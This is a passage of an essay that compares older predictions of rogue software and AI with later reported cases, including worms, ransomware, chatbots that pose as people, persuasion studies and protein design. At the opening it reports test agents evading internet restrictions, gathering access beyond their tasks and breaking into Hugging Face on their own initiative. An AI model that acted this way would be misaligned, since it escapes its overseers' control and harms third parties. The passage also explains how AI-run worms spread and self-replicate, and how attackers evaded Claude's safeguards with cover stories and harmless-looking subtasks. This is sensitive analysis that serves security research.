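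Speed mattered, though much less than in Vinge's story. The agents took four hours to find their cheat, and OpenAI took eleven days after the message board was rebuilt to notice what they were doing. The agents also had an advantage over a single prisoner, because hundreds of them could work at once and share what they found.

These agents also had a different motive from Vinge's prisoner, who wants to be free. They wanted internet access because they thought it would help them pass a test. Omohundro's argument fits this better than Vinge's, since access and credentials were means to a goal. But some agents drifted from their tasks and collected access for the group, even though this didn't help their own work.

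In Vinge's essay, superhuman machines end the human era, and people cannot recover from a failure of confinement. In July, OpenAI ended the episode by stopping the test runs. Nobody has reported that the model copied itself to computers outside the company, so it still depended on machines that OpenAI could turn off.

### Verdicts

This threat is rated "has happened" because agents got around OpenAI's limits on internet access in May, July and September 2026. Only the July escape is known to have led to a large break-in at another company.

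Both predictions centered on a person releasing the machine, but the harm happened without anyone doing so. OpenAI had asked the agents to break into test software, and they attacked a real company on their own initiative. Training gatekeepers to resist persuasion would not have protected Hugging Face, though better isolation and someone reading the logs might have. Yudkowsky deserves some credit for noticing that limited internet access would be an obvious way out, but he mentioned it only to exclude it from the game.

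## Programs that spread, extort and break in on their own

Novelists and security researchers long expected hostile software to copy itself and extort money. They also imagined programs that could break into computers as well as a skilled hacker can. In most of their accounts, a person releases the program and it then runs unsupervised. Much of this came true before language models existed, which makes it easier to see what AI has added. No one has reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face copied themselves or demanded money.

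### Tapeworms

In John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), a fugitive programmer writes network programs called tapeworms. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) opens with a passage from the novel about the best of them. This tapeworm breeds by itself, and nobody can kill it while the network exists, because a copy of any lost segment survives on another machine. It also picks up new parts as it travels, so even the programmer no longer knows exactly what it contains.

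Shoch and Hupp worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and wanted to put idle computers to use. Their worm consisted of segments running on different machines. When it needed another segment, it looked for a free machine and copied the program there. The centre's Alto computers had room in memory for only one program at a time (Cox, 2008, *Worms and Distributed Computations*). Shoch and Hupp used their worms for real work, including an animation system that ran on several machines at once. The hard part was controlling the number of copies. One small worm left running overnight crashed dozens of machines.

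Others soon released programs that spread without permission. In December 1987 an electronic Christmas card brought down IBM's worldwide network. It mailed itself onward each time a recipient ran it. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that spread without any action by users and overloaded thousands of machines on the early internet.

### The arithmetic of a worm

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, worked out how fast a program could spread on its own. They started from Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001. Each infected server tried random internet addresses and copied itself to any server it found with the same flaw.

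Let *a* be the share of vulnerable servers that already have the worm. Let K be the number of servers that one infected server can find and infect per hour at the start, when almost all the others are clean. Later on, a share *a* of the vulnerable servers it finds already have the worm, so it adds only K(1 − a) per hour. The infected share therefore grows at the rate

da/dt = K a (1 − a)

and the solution is

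a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

where t is the time in hours and T is the moment when the worm has reached half the vulnerable servers. The same equation describes an epidemic in which anyone can infect anyone else. Staniford and colleagues fitted it to hourly counts of the worm's probes at one site and got K = 1.8 and T = 11.9, or just before noon Central time on July 19.

| Time on July 19, 2001 | K(t − T) | Share infected |
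|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | −7.02 | 0.09% |
| 10:00 | −3.42 | 3.2% |
| 11:00 | −1.62 | 16.5% |
| 11:54 | 0 | 50% |
| 13:00 | 1.98 | 87.9% |
| 14:00 | 3.78 | 97.8% |

In the early hours the number of infected servers doubled every 23 minutes (ln 2 ÷ 1.8 hours). The curve is steepest when half the vulnerable servers are infected, where it rises by K/4, or 45% of all vulnerable servers per hour. Code Red infected roughly 359,000 machines, so the equation gives a peak of about 2,700 new infections a minute. Other researchers measured a peak of over 2,000 a minute, so the estimate is close for such a simple model.

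K rises with the number of vulnerable servers, because the worm's random guesses find one more often. Code Red stopped spreading that night and started again on August 1, with a K of about 0.7. Its code had not changed, so the drop from 1.8 meant that administrators had repaired more than half of the vulnerable servers in eleven days, leaving about 39% (0.7 ÷ 1.8).

Staniford and colleagues then considered a better-designed worm, which could search faster and skip the slow beginning by starting from a prepared list of likely victims. They predicted that such a worm could infect most vulnerable machines in a few minutes to an hour, before people could respond.

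In January 2003, five months after "How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time" was presented, the Slammer worm confirmed the paper's prediction about how fast a worm could spread. Slammer attacked Microsoft's database software, doubling about every 8.5 seconds at first and reaching roughly 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. That doubling time implies that each infected machine initially infected about 290 others per hour, some 160 times the rate for Code Red. Slammer needed no prepared list of vulnerable machines, because the whole worm fitted into one small packet and each copy sent out packets without waiting for replies.

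The equation is less accurate for Slammer's later minutes. With the constant K at 290 and one of 75,000 machines infected at the start, it predicts that the worm would infect 90% of them in under three minutes. The actual spread was slower because the worm's own traffic clogged the network. Slammer contained no destructive code, but the congestion put cash machines out of service.

### Worms that work out their own attacks

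Two worms did far more damage in 2017. WannaCry disrupted Britain's National Health Service, and NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage worldwide. Both used a flaw for which a patch had existed for months. A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so it can't enter a machine that is protected against all of them.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm without this limitation. It uses a freely downloadable language model that runs on a single graphics processor. The model examines each machine, devises an attack for it and tries something else if the attack fails. When the worm captures a computer with a suitable processor, it installs another copy of the model there. That copy can also direct copies of the worm on weaker devices.

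The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security flaws. On average it gained control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. In some runs the chain of copies reached seven generations. The worm also read public advisories and used them to exploit three flaws disclosed after the model's training ended. It is closer to Brunner's tapeworm than any earlier program, since its makers could not have listed all its attacks in advance.

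The worm spread slowly, though. Growing from one machine to about 20 out of 33 in a week corresponds to a K of roughly 0.02 per hour, nearly 80 times lower than Code Red's. This estimate is crude because the worm may have run out of easy targets before the week was over. The network's makers had also filled it with flaws, but they had deliberately left out anything that would help the worm hide. Page (2026) reported in *'You can't patch your way out of it'* that some experts saw no reason to panic.

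Other researchers have tested whether a model can copy itself to a second computer. Earlier tests gave the model access to that computer, and one open model succeeded 70% of the time. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) required the model to break in first, then transfer a language model's weights and get the copy to answer questions.

| Model | Released | Attempts that produced a working copy |
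|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

These rates exclude attempts that the model refused, which made up more than half of GPT-5.4's attempts. They also don't measure self-copying in the strict sense, because the Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights and copied Qwen, an open model, instead. Qwen models did copy themselves, and the most successful did so in 33% of attempts. After a single prompt, that model also spread through a chain of four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

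At that pace each copy takes about 54 minutes. If every attempt succeeded and a new target were always available, K would be about 1.1 per hour, not far below Code Red's. Neither condition is realistic. The researchers gave the model the address of each target, which had one easy flaw, accessible login details and an expensive graphics processor. Air and colleagues expect finding such machines on the open internet to be the main obstacle.

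The researchers had also told the models to replicate. They note that success rates on the UK AI Security Institute's own replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but that the institute reported no spontaneous attempts.

Outside laboratories, there is no well-documented outbreak of a worm directed by a language model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers the most notable abuses of the company's models over eight months and describes no such outbreak. A month later, Anthropic identified AI worms as a new threat, according to *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026).

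### Why a ransom needs two keys

One of the first ransom programs arrived on a floppy disk in 1989. It offered information about AIDS, but after 90 restarts it scrambled the user's hard drive and displayed a demand for a "license fee". The scheme failed technically because the key to unscramble the drive was inside the program, where an expert could extract it.

*Cryptovirology* (Young and Yung, 1996) explained why any such program would fail in the same way, and how an attacker could avoid this. Ordinary encryption uses the same key to lock and unlock a file. A virus that locks files this way must contain the key at some point, so the victim can take the virus apart and find it. An attacker can instead use public-key encryption, which has two keys. Anyone can lock a file with the public key, but only the private key unlocks it, and working out the private key from the public one would take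 an impossible amount of computation.

A virus that carries only the public key can encrypt a victim's data but not decrypt it, just as anyone can snap an open padlock shut without having its key. The victim may understand the virus perfectly and still be unable to undo the damage. The virus writer, who holds the private key, can undo it easily and can therefore demand payment for doing so.

The attacker still had a problem, because the first victim to pay could pass the private key to all the others. Young and Yung solved this by having the virus create a new ordinary key on each machine, lock the files with it, and then lock that key with the public one. The victim sends the locked key with the payment and gets back a key that works only on their own files. Young and Yung built a test version for the Macintosh that took up less than seven kilobytes and finished in twelve seconds.

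Young and Yung recommended backups as a defence, since a victim with a recent copy has no reason to pay. But few people took the threat seriously. In their 2017 retrospective, also called *Cryptovirology*, they recall audiences insisting that the attack achieved nothing more than deleting a hard drive would, or that no victim would ever pay.

Criminals also took little notice of the idea until around 2012. Many of them ran fake antivirus scams instead, which nearly vanished in 2011 after a crackdown on the card payments they relied on. Bitcoin, which appeared in 2009, gave extortionists a way to collect money that no card company could block. In 2017 Young and Yung cited an estimate that ransomware was a $1 billion-a-year business. One Hollywood hospital had paid $17,000 in bitcoin to get its data back. WannaCry, which demanded ransoms and spread on its own, combined Young and Yung's idea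 with Brunner's and locked more than 200,000 computers in over 150 countries.

The retrospective also credits the 1996 paper with proposing that attackers could extort electronic money, as they now do with bitcoin. In the original paper, though, a virus locks up the victim's own electronic money, and the attacker demands half of it in return for the rest. For ordinary files, the paper mentions only "a suitable ransom", and the virus displays its author's phone number. Young and Yung described the locking mechanism correctly but were less precise about how victims would pay.

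### Extortion with a coding agent

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, and government and religious institutions. Claude searched for ways in, collected passwords and helped decide which files to take. It then used the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay, and wrote the ransom notes, some of which demanded more than $500,000. Anthropic gives no figure for how many victims paid.

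The criminal threatened to publish the victims' data and did not encrypt anything, so backups were no help. Young and Yung's explanation of why a victim would need the attacker therefore did not apply. Their paper did include a virus that steals information, but for spying, and another that returns the victim's files in exchange for a document the attacker wants.

AI mainly replaced labour here. Someone has to read a hospital's accounts to set a ransom it can just about afford, and a gang attacking 17 organizations would once have needed several people to do that work. Anthropic's report also describes another criminal who sold ransomware of the 1996 kind for $400 to $1,200 but could not have written the encryption without Claude. That August, New York University announced that language models can carry out a complete ransomware attack on their own. Piracy Monitor's *Anthropic AI attacked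 by autonomous AI platform* lists this finding.

### Hackers in novels

In Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981), a mysterious figure who is taking over the world's computers turns out to be a security program that a US government agency abandoned without switching it off. In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), an AI needs human help to remove the restrictions on it, so it uses a man it controls to hire a burnt-out hacker. Daniel Suarez's *Daemon* (2006) features a program that starts killing people and recruiting followers once it finds news of its author's death. The program follows instructions he left for events he foresaw, and has no intelligence of its own.

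In all three books the software pursues a goal without supervision, and in *Neuromancer* and *Daemon* it gives people orders. In most of the real cases, people direct the software.

### Thirty targets and a handful of break-ins

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

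A person entered a target. Several copies of Claude Code then mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote an attack and reported back. In one example, this took Claude one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reading the report and approving the break-in. Once inside, Claude tested stolen passwords, searched databases and sorted what it found by its value to a spy. People decided whether to use the passwords and which data to keep.

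The operators got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also split the attack into small jobs that each looked harmless. This reverses the deception in *Neuromancer*, where the AI conceals its purpose from the hacker.

Claude made mistakes that a human spy would probably not make. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

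### Doubts about the account

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the "tactical work". It based this on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but it doesn't define a unit of work. Counting commands would give the AI a high share, because software issues commands faster than people do. But people chose the target, which may matter more than a thousand scans.

The report names no victims and includes no technical traces, such as server addresses, that would let other companies search their own records for the same intruders. Dan Tentler, a security specialist, asked in Ars Technica why attackers should get compliance from models so readily when everyone else gets refusals. Anthropic corrected its first announcement, which said there were thousands of requests per second, when there were thousands in total, often several per second. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attacks,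 describes the group's connection to China only as "likely".

Anthropic sells AI for defending networks and ends its report by recommending such tools, so it has an interest in making the threat look serious. But it also admits that a simple cover story got past its own safeguards, which reflects badly on its product. The account of the campaign is credible, and later cases have made it more so, though nobody outside the company can check the 80–90% figure.

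### State and criminal cases in 2026

The September 2026 report is easier to check because it names malicious programs and lists technical traces for several groups. The Russian case also has some outside support, since Anthropic's identification of the group fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian espionage group, and Microsoft had described the same hotel Wi-Fi attack in July.

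| Who | Targets | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian spies | More than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe; e-mail stolen from at least eight | Ran phishing, sorted stolen data, rebuilt malware that security products had detected | Chose each target and refined the AI's instructions |
| An affiliate of the ShinyHunters extortion gang | A software provider and about 200 of its customers | Nearly all of the work | Set general goals |
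| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organizations | Searched for unknown software flaws around the clock | Built the system and worked on some break-ins themselves |
| One French-speaking political activist | 42 organizations, at least 14 of them breached | Wrote attack code, scouted targets, reviewed findings | Chose the targets and published the stolen data |

The Russian group's malware system is the clearest technical advance. Defenders normally slow spies down by learning to recognize their tools, which are expensive to replace. In this system, AI agents watched for detections and kept altering the programs until security products no longer recognized them. The activist's campaign shows how much one person can now do. It included a search engine for looking up members and supporters of a political movement, built from newly stolen records and tens of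 millions of leaked ones.

Several groups ran their attacks on stolen access to AI services. One ShinyHunters victim unknowingly paid for about three weeks of attacks on other organizations. Guan and colleagues' worm also shifts its computing costs to its victims by running its model on their hardware.

Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that humans were often overseers in these operations. Anthropic says people kept control of choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them. Some jobs ran unattended, such as a scheduled program that renewed the Russian group's stolen access. But several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step, and none depended on a kind of attack new to defenders.

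Anthropic chose these cases because they were striking. The 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 are a broader sample. Of these, 67.3% had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out more by how well they coordinate AI systems than by their own technical skill. Both sets of cases include only people whom Anthropic caught misusing its own models.

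### Verdicts

Programs that spread on their own have repeatedly done harm. Staniford and colleagues' fast worm came about as described, without AI. Brunner's tapeworm partly came true, because real worms spread from machine to machine without help but did not acquire new abilities on the way. A language model can supply those abilities, but so far has done so only in tests. People released the real worms deliberately, though nobody steered them afterwards.

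Extortion by encryption, described in 1996, now happens repeatedly, and it too became an industry without AI. Criminals also extort money by threatening to publish stolen data. AI has made both methods cheaper and opened them to people who could not write the software, but in every case here a person was seeking the money.

AI has also broken into computer systems repeatedly. Conventional worms could already enter any machine with the right flaw. AI software can also study a particular organization and find its own way in. The novelists foresaw that skill, but they expected the software to have its own reasons for using it. In the espionage and criminal cases, people directed the software for their own reasons. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which nobody directed, is closer to what the novels described.

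## Bots that pass for people

Chatterbots, programs that hold a conversation, exploit people's habit of assuming that whoever answers them is human. A fraudster could use one to talk a computer's owner into handing over the password, without needing a fault in the software as a worm does. People were mistaking chatterbots for humans by the 1980s, when the programs were still crude.

### Julia and its admirers

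ELIZA, written by Joseph Weizenbaum at MIT in the 1960s, looked for key words in what a person typed and returned a stock reply. In May 1989 Mark Humphrys, a student in Dublin, connected his own version of ELIZA to a university network under the name MGonz and left it running while he went out. According to Internet Underground's *Invasion of the Internet Imposters* (1996), a student in Iowa talked to it that evening and gave away details of his sex life, apparently without realizing that he was talking to a program.

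Michael Mauldin of Carnegie Mellon University built the chatbot Julia in 1990 for TinyMUD, a family of text-based online games, where it logged in just as a human player would. It gave directions, remembered who had been around and talked about hockey. *A sociological look at muds, Julia, and those who interact with her* (Foner, 1993) reproduces part of a log from July 1992 in which a player called Barry courts Julia for 13 days. He asked several times how it could type so fast. Once it blamed premenstrual syndrome, and he promised not to bother it in that state but kept asking questions. Mauldin later told *Time* that the man had mistaken the program's brush-offs for coyness.

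Most players realized sooner that Julia was a bot. One woman thought at first that Julia was a dull hockey fan, then noticed that it kept asking the same questions. Experienced players checked the list of who was online, because a name that had been connected for days without a pause was probably a bot.

Until 1994, a program posting as "Serdar Argic" searched Usenet, a network of discussion groups, for key words and replied with insults and claims that Armenians had massacred Muslims during the First World War. It sent hundreds of replies a day, including a wave every Thanksgiving in response to Americans' posts about turkey. Internet Underground claimed that someone paid by Turkish intelligence ran the bot, but its only source was unnamed.

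### From nuisance to fraud

Andrew Leonard's book *Bots* (1997) collected many such programs. According to a review in Kirkus Reviews, Leonard predicted that the damage would grow as bots became smarter. The review's examples are mostly of vandalism and harassment, such as a bot that deleted messages about minority groups.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2000) distinguished physical attacks on equipment and "syntactic" attacks on software from "semantic" attacks, which exploit how people interpret what they read, a classification he took from Martin Libicki, a writer on warfare. In August 2000, someone sent a press-release service a forged e-mail announcing that the chief executive of Emulex, a technology company, had resigned. News sites repeated it, and the share price fell from $113 to $43 before anyone exposed the hoax. Schneier predicted that semantic attacks would soon be more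 serious than the other kinds, partly because one anonymous person could now reach a vast audience at almost no cost. But a person had written the Emulex forgery, and Schneier's argument did not depend on sophisticated software.

Other researchers looked for ways to keep bots out. In *Verification of a human in the loop*, Naor proposed making users of a web service solve a problem that is easy for people but hard for programs. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues formalized the idea in *CAPTCHA*. They mention a 1999 online poll on the best graduate school in computer science, in which students at MIT and Carnegie Mellon wrote programs to vote. MIT won with 21,156 votes to Carnegie Mellon's 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000.

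A CAPTCHA works only if people pass it more often than programs do. Suppose a person passes with probability β and the best program with probability η. The probabilities of passing m times in a row are then βᵐ and ηᵐ. If β is 0.9 and η is 0.1, two rounds let through 81% of people and 1% of programs. But if η equals β, repeating the test never separates them, and the test can't keep bots out of an online poll. Von Ahn and colleagues still considered this a kind of success, because whoever broke the test would have solved a useful problem in AI.

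In December 2007 a Russian website advertised a program that seemed to combine all of this. CyberLover could flirt with ten women at once and persuade them to give their phone numbers, according to the advertisement quoted in Reuters' *Russian Bot Stalks Chat-Room Women* (2007). Fried (2007) reported in *Warning sounded over 'flirting robots'* that PC Tools, an Australian security company, had warned that the program could start ten relationships in half an hour and compile a file on each person with a name, contact details and photographs. At that rate, one copy could start 480 relationships a day.

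The seller denied that CyberLover was meant for identity fraud. PC Tools, which sold protection against such threats, admitted it had no exact figures on how widely people used the program. Neither report names a victim. CyberLover is therefore better evidence of what people feared in 2007 than of what was actually happening.

Together these sources describe a pathway in which a program imitates a person, the victim comes to trust it, and then gives it information or money. Software can repeat this far more often than a human fraudster could. The economics are simple. If a share p of the people contacted pay an average of v, and each conversation costs c, the fraudster earns

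pv − c

per conversation. Take some invented figures, in which one person in a thousand pays $500, so that pv is $0.50. If a hired writer costs $2 per conversation, the fraud loses $1.50 each time. If software costs five cents, it earns 45 cents, even though the software is no more convincing than the writer.

### Passing the Turing test

In 1950, Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Programs did so badly that *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) called an annual contest based on the test inappropriate for the technology of the time.

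For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a three-party version of the test with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each judge had five minutes to chat with a person and an AI system side by side before saying which was the person. The analysis covered 1,023 games. Some models received only a brief instruction to seem human and some background information. Others were also told to play an introverted 19-year-old who knows internet culture, writes very short messages and never ends a sentence with a full stop.

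| System | Judges who took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with the persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without it | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without it | 21% |

A judge guessing at random would pick the machine as the human half the time. The judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often, so they found it more convincing than the real people it competed against. ELIZA's low score shows that they were not just guessing.

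The researchers had also dealt with Barry's question about typing speed. They delayed each reply by about a second, plus 0.3 seconds for each character in the reply, 0.03 seconds for each character in the message before it, and a little random "thinking" time. A 30-character answer to a 40-character question would take about 12 seconds.

Most judges made small talk, which worked poorly. Judges did better when they wrote something strange or told the witness to ignore its instructions. People who often used chatbots were no better at spotting them.

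The test was harder for the models than a real fraud in one way, because every judge knew that one of the two was a machine, and someone on a dating site has no such warning. But the conversations lasted only five minutes, and Julia's repetitions gave it away over days. The results show that a model can pass for a stranger in a short chat, which is enough for a first approach, but not how well it could keep up the deception through a month of courtship.

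### What makes a model persuasive

To be useful to a fraudster, a bot that passes for a person must also persuade the victim to act. The best evidence on persuasion comes from politics, and it is far stronger than the evidence from the handful of AI-box games.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people by 11.8 points, measured as the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect remained a month later.

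Giving the models personal information added only 0.4 points on average, although many people had feared that AI would persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person. Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. The choice of post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points. An inexpensive method also made small models more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade best, and always sent that one. This raised the effect of a model with only 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9.

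Giving people lots of facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It moved them by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values did less. But the facts were less reliable when there were more of them. The March version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, and 78% otherwise. Lying did not seem to be what persuaded people, because telling a model to invent facts made it no more persuasive.

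A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI beat randomly chosen volunteers by 8.2 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours.

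The AI won by writing more than the human debaters. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

The restricted AI seemed more human to the people it talked to but persuaded them less, which complicates early writers' assumption that a bot would have to seem human before it could persuade anyone. A bot that sends 294 words at once will persuade people to support a policy, but they will hardly believe it is human. A fraudster posing as a lover would therefore have to give up much of AI's advantage in persuasion.

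In the last experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7. This is the closest test of the payment step, though the sums were small and the charity was real.

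When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is a concern for an election campaign but not for a fraudster, whose victim needs to believe the story only until the payment goes through.

### Fraud before and after language models

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024. Of that, investment fraud made up about $6.6 billion, and romance and confidence fraud about $670 million. These figures don't separate frauds that used AI from those that didn't, so they can't show how much AI added to the losses.

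Much of the online scam industry grew without such bots. In 2023 the UN human rights office estimated that criminals might be holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia and forcing them to run scams. The people who warned about CyberLover did not foresee that fraudsters would reach this scale by using forced labour.

AI has made this work cheaper and easier to do in foreign languages. Anthropic's 2025 misuse report describes a bot on the messaging service Telegram, with more than 10,000 monthly users, that helped people run romance scams. It recommended Claude for writing emotionally intelligent messages, so a scammer could charm someone whose language they spoke badly. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes a group, probably in Cambodia, that offered people high pay for trivial online tasks and later asked them for money. The group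 used ChatGPT to translate its messages into languages including Swahili and Haitian Creole.

Fake voices and video are newer. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. In May 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were sending AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials. Like the Emulex hoax of 2000, the Arup fraud relied on a forged message from a company's leadership, but one phone call to Emulex would have exposed the earlier forgery. A familiar face or voice is now weaker proof of identity, and calling back on a known number is a better check.

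### Campaigns that few people saw

Political campaigns have adopted the same tools. OpenAI's June 2025 report describes an operation, probably Chinese, that wrote comments criticizing a Taiwanese video game and then an article claiming that the game faced a widespread backlash. Most of the influence campaigns in the report attracted little attention from real people.

Anthropic's *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms* (2025) describes a more advanced case. A commercial operator used Claude to run more than 100 fake social-media accounts for political clients in several countries. Claude wrote the accounts' comments and decided when each one should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral.

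In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that such results are weak evidence about what is coming. They describe groups of AI agents that keep stable identities, join communities, test which messages work and coordinate without posting identical text. Such a swarm could make a fringe opinion look like a consensus, and platforms that search for copied messages would miss it.

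The low reach of past campaigns is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies can report only the campaigns they catch, and clumsy ones are easier to catch. Likes and shares also don't measure the influence of a long private conversation. But the warning about swarms rests mostly on what agents could do, and agents that can write still need an audience. Even if a campaign got 10,000 people in an electorate of ten million to hold a long political conversation with its bots, and moved each of them by 12.9 points, average opinion would move by about 0.013 points. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that differences in how many people see a message usually matter more than differences in how persuasive it is, and that few people outside a paid survey will discuss policy for 15 minutes.

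AI makes each false account cheaper to run, but the audience's attention is still scarce. In 1994, Serdar Argic could post constantly but mostly annoyed its readers. A swarm would overcome this problem only if real people joined its conversations and spread its message. Anthropic's case shows an operator trying to do that, but without success on a large scale.

### Verdicts

Criminals repeatedly use AI to pass for someone else and commit fraud. AI-run influence campaigns also happen repeatedly, but they have not been seen to cause large shifts in opinion. The shifts that have been measured come from tests.

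The early writers' predictions of fraud partly came true. Victims trusted a person who did not exist, or a false copy of a real person, and paid. But the writers expected a program to conduct the whole deception, whereas in the documented frauds people ran the scheme and used AI for its words, faces and voices. The writers were right that automation would make deception cheap, but they underestimated how far criminals could expand it with human labour. People directed the harm in all these cases, including the campaign that used Claude to decide when its false accounts would post.

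## AI that orders the parts for a biological or nanotechnological weapon

A fraudster's bot asks its victim for money. In the same 2008 chapter that discusses Hibbard's smiling faces, Yudkowsky described an AI that needs a pair of hands. It has just made itself far more intelligent than people and has an internet connection, but no means of changing the physical world quickly. He suggested one way it might get them:

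1. The AI solves protein folding, well enough to write DNA sequences for proteins that will do particular jobs together.
2. It e-mails the sequences to commercial laboratories, which make the molecules and send them by courier. Some already advertised a turnaround of 72 hours.
3. It pays, blackmails or tricks somebody into receiving the vials and mixing them.
4. The proteins form a crude machine in liquid that takes instructions from outside, perhaps as sound from a loudspeaker attached to the beaker.
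5. That machine builds a better one, and so on, until the AI has self-replicating machines that assemble matter with atomic precision.

Yudkowsky imagined that the whole process might take about a week. He offered the scenario as an illustration, and expected a superintelligence to think of something better or to switch to another path if one failed. If a step fails, that is therefore evidence against this route more than against his general claim, which is much harder to test.

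Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had worried about people making such weapons, rather than AI. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons tended to require large programmes. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would remove those obstacles, so that small groups could cause "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", and that anything able to copy itself would multiply the damage. He was thinking partly of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, and wrote that we were lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

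### Proteins to order

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. For about fifty years biologists tried to predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids. Since 1994 they have held a regular contest in which programs predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind, did so well in 2020 that the organizers considered the problem largely solved for single proteins. Its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs new proteins.

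The week-long scenario Yudkowsky imagined did not begin in 2020, because AlphaFold was a specialized program that predicted protein structures after learning from decades of people's measurements, and it could not send e-mail. The AI in his scenario also needed to solve the reverse problem of finding a protein that does a given job.

General-purpose models can now do some of this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, each meant to bind to one of five targets. Specialized models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose candidates, and the company Onava made and tested 322 of them. Of these, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, notes that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design program, gave a rate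 of 19%, though the two tests may not have been equally hard. When the models only had to rewrite parts of existing antibodies, about two thirds of the results still bound.

A Japanese summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), says the models are still weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, which was Yudkowsky's first step. It adds that binding is only an early stage and does not show whether a protein is stable or does anything useful.

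Suppose, generously, that a protein machine needs five new parts and that each design works with probability 0.109. With one design per part, the chance that all five work is

0.109⁵ ≈ 0.000015

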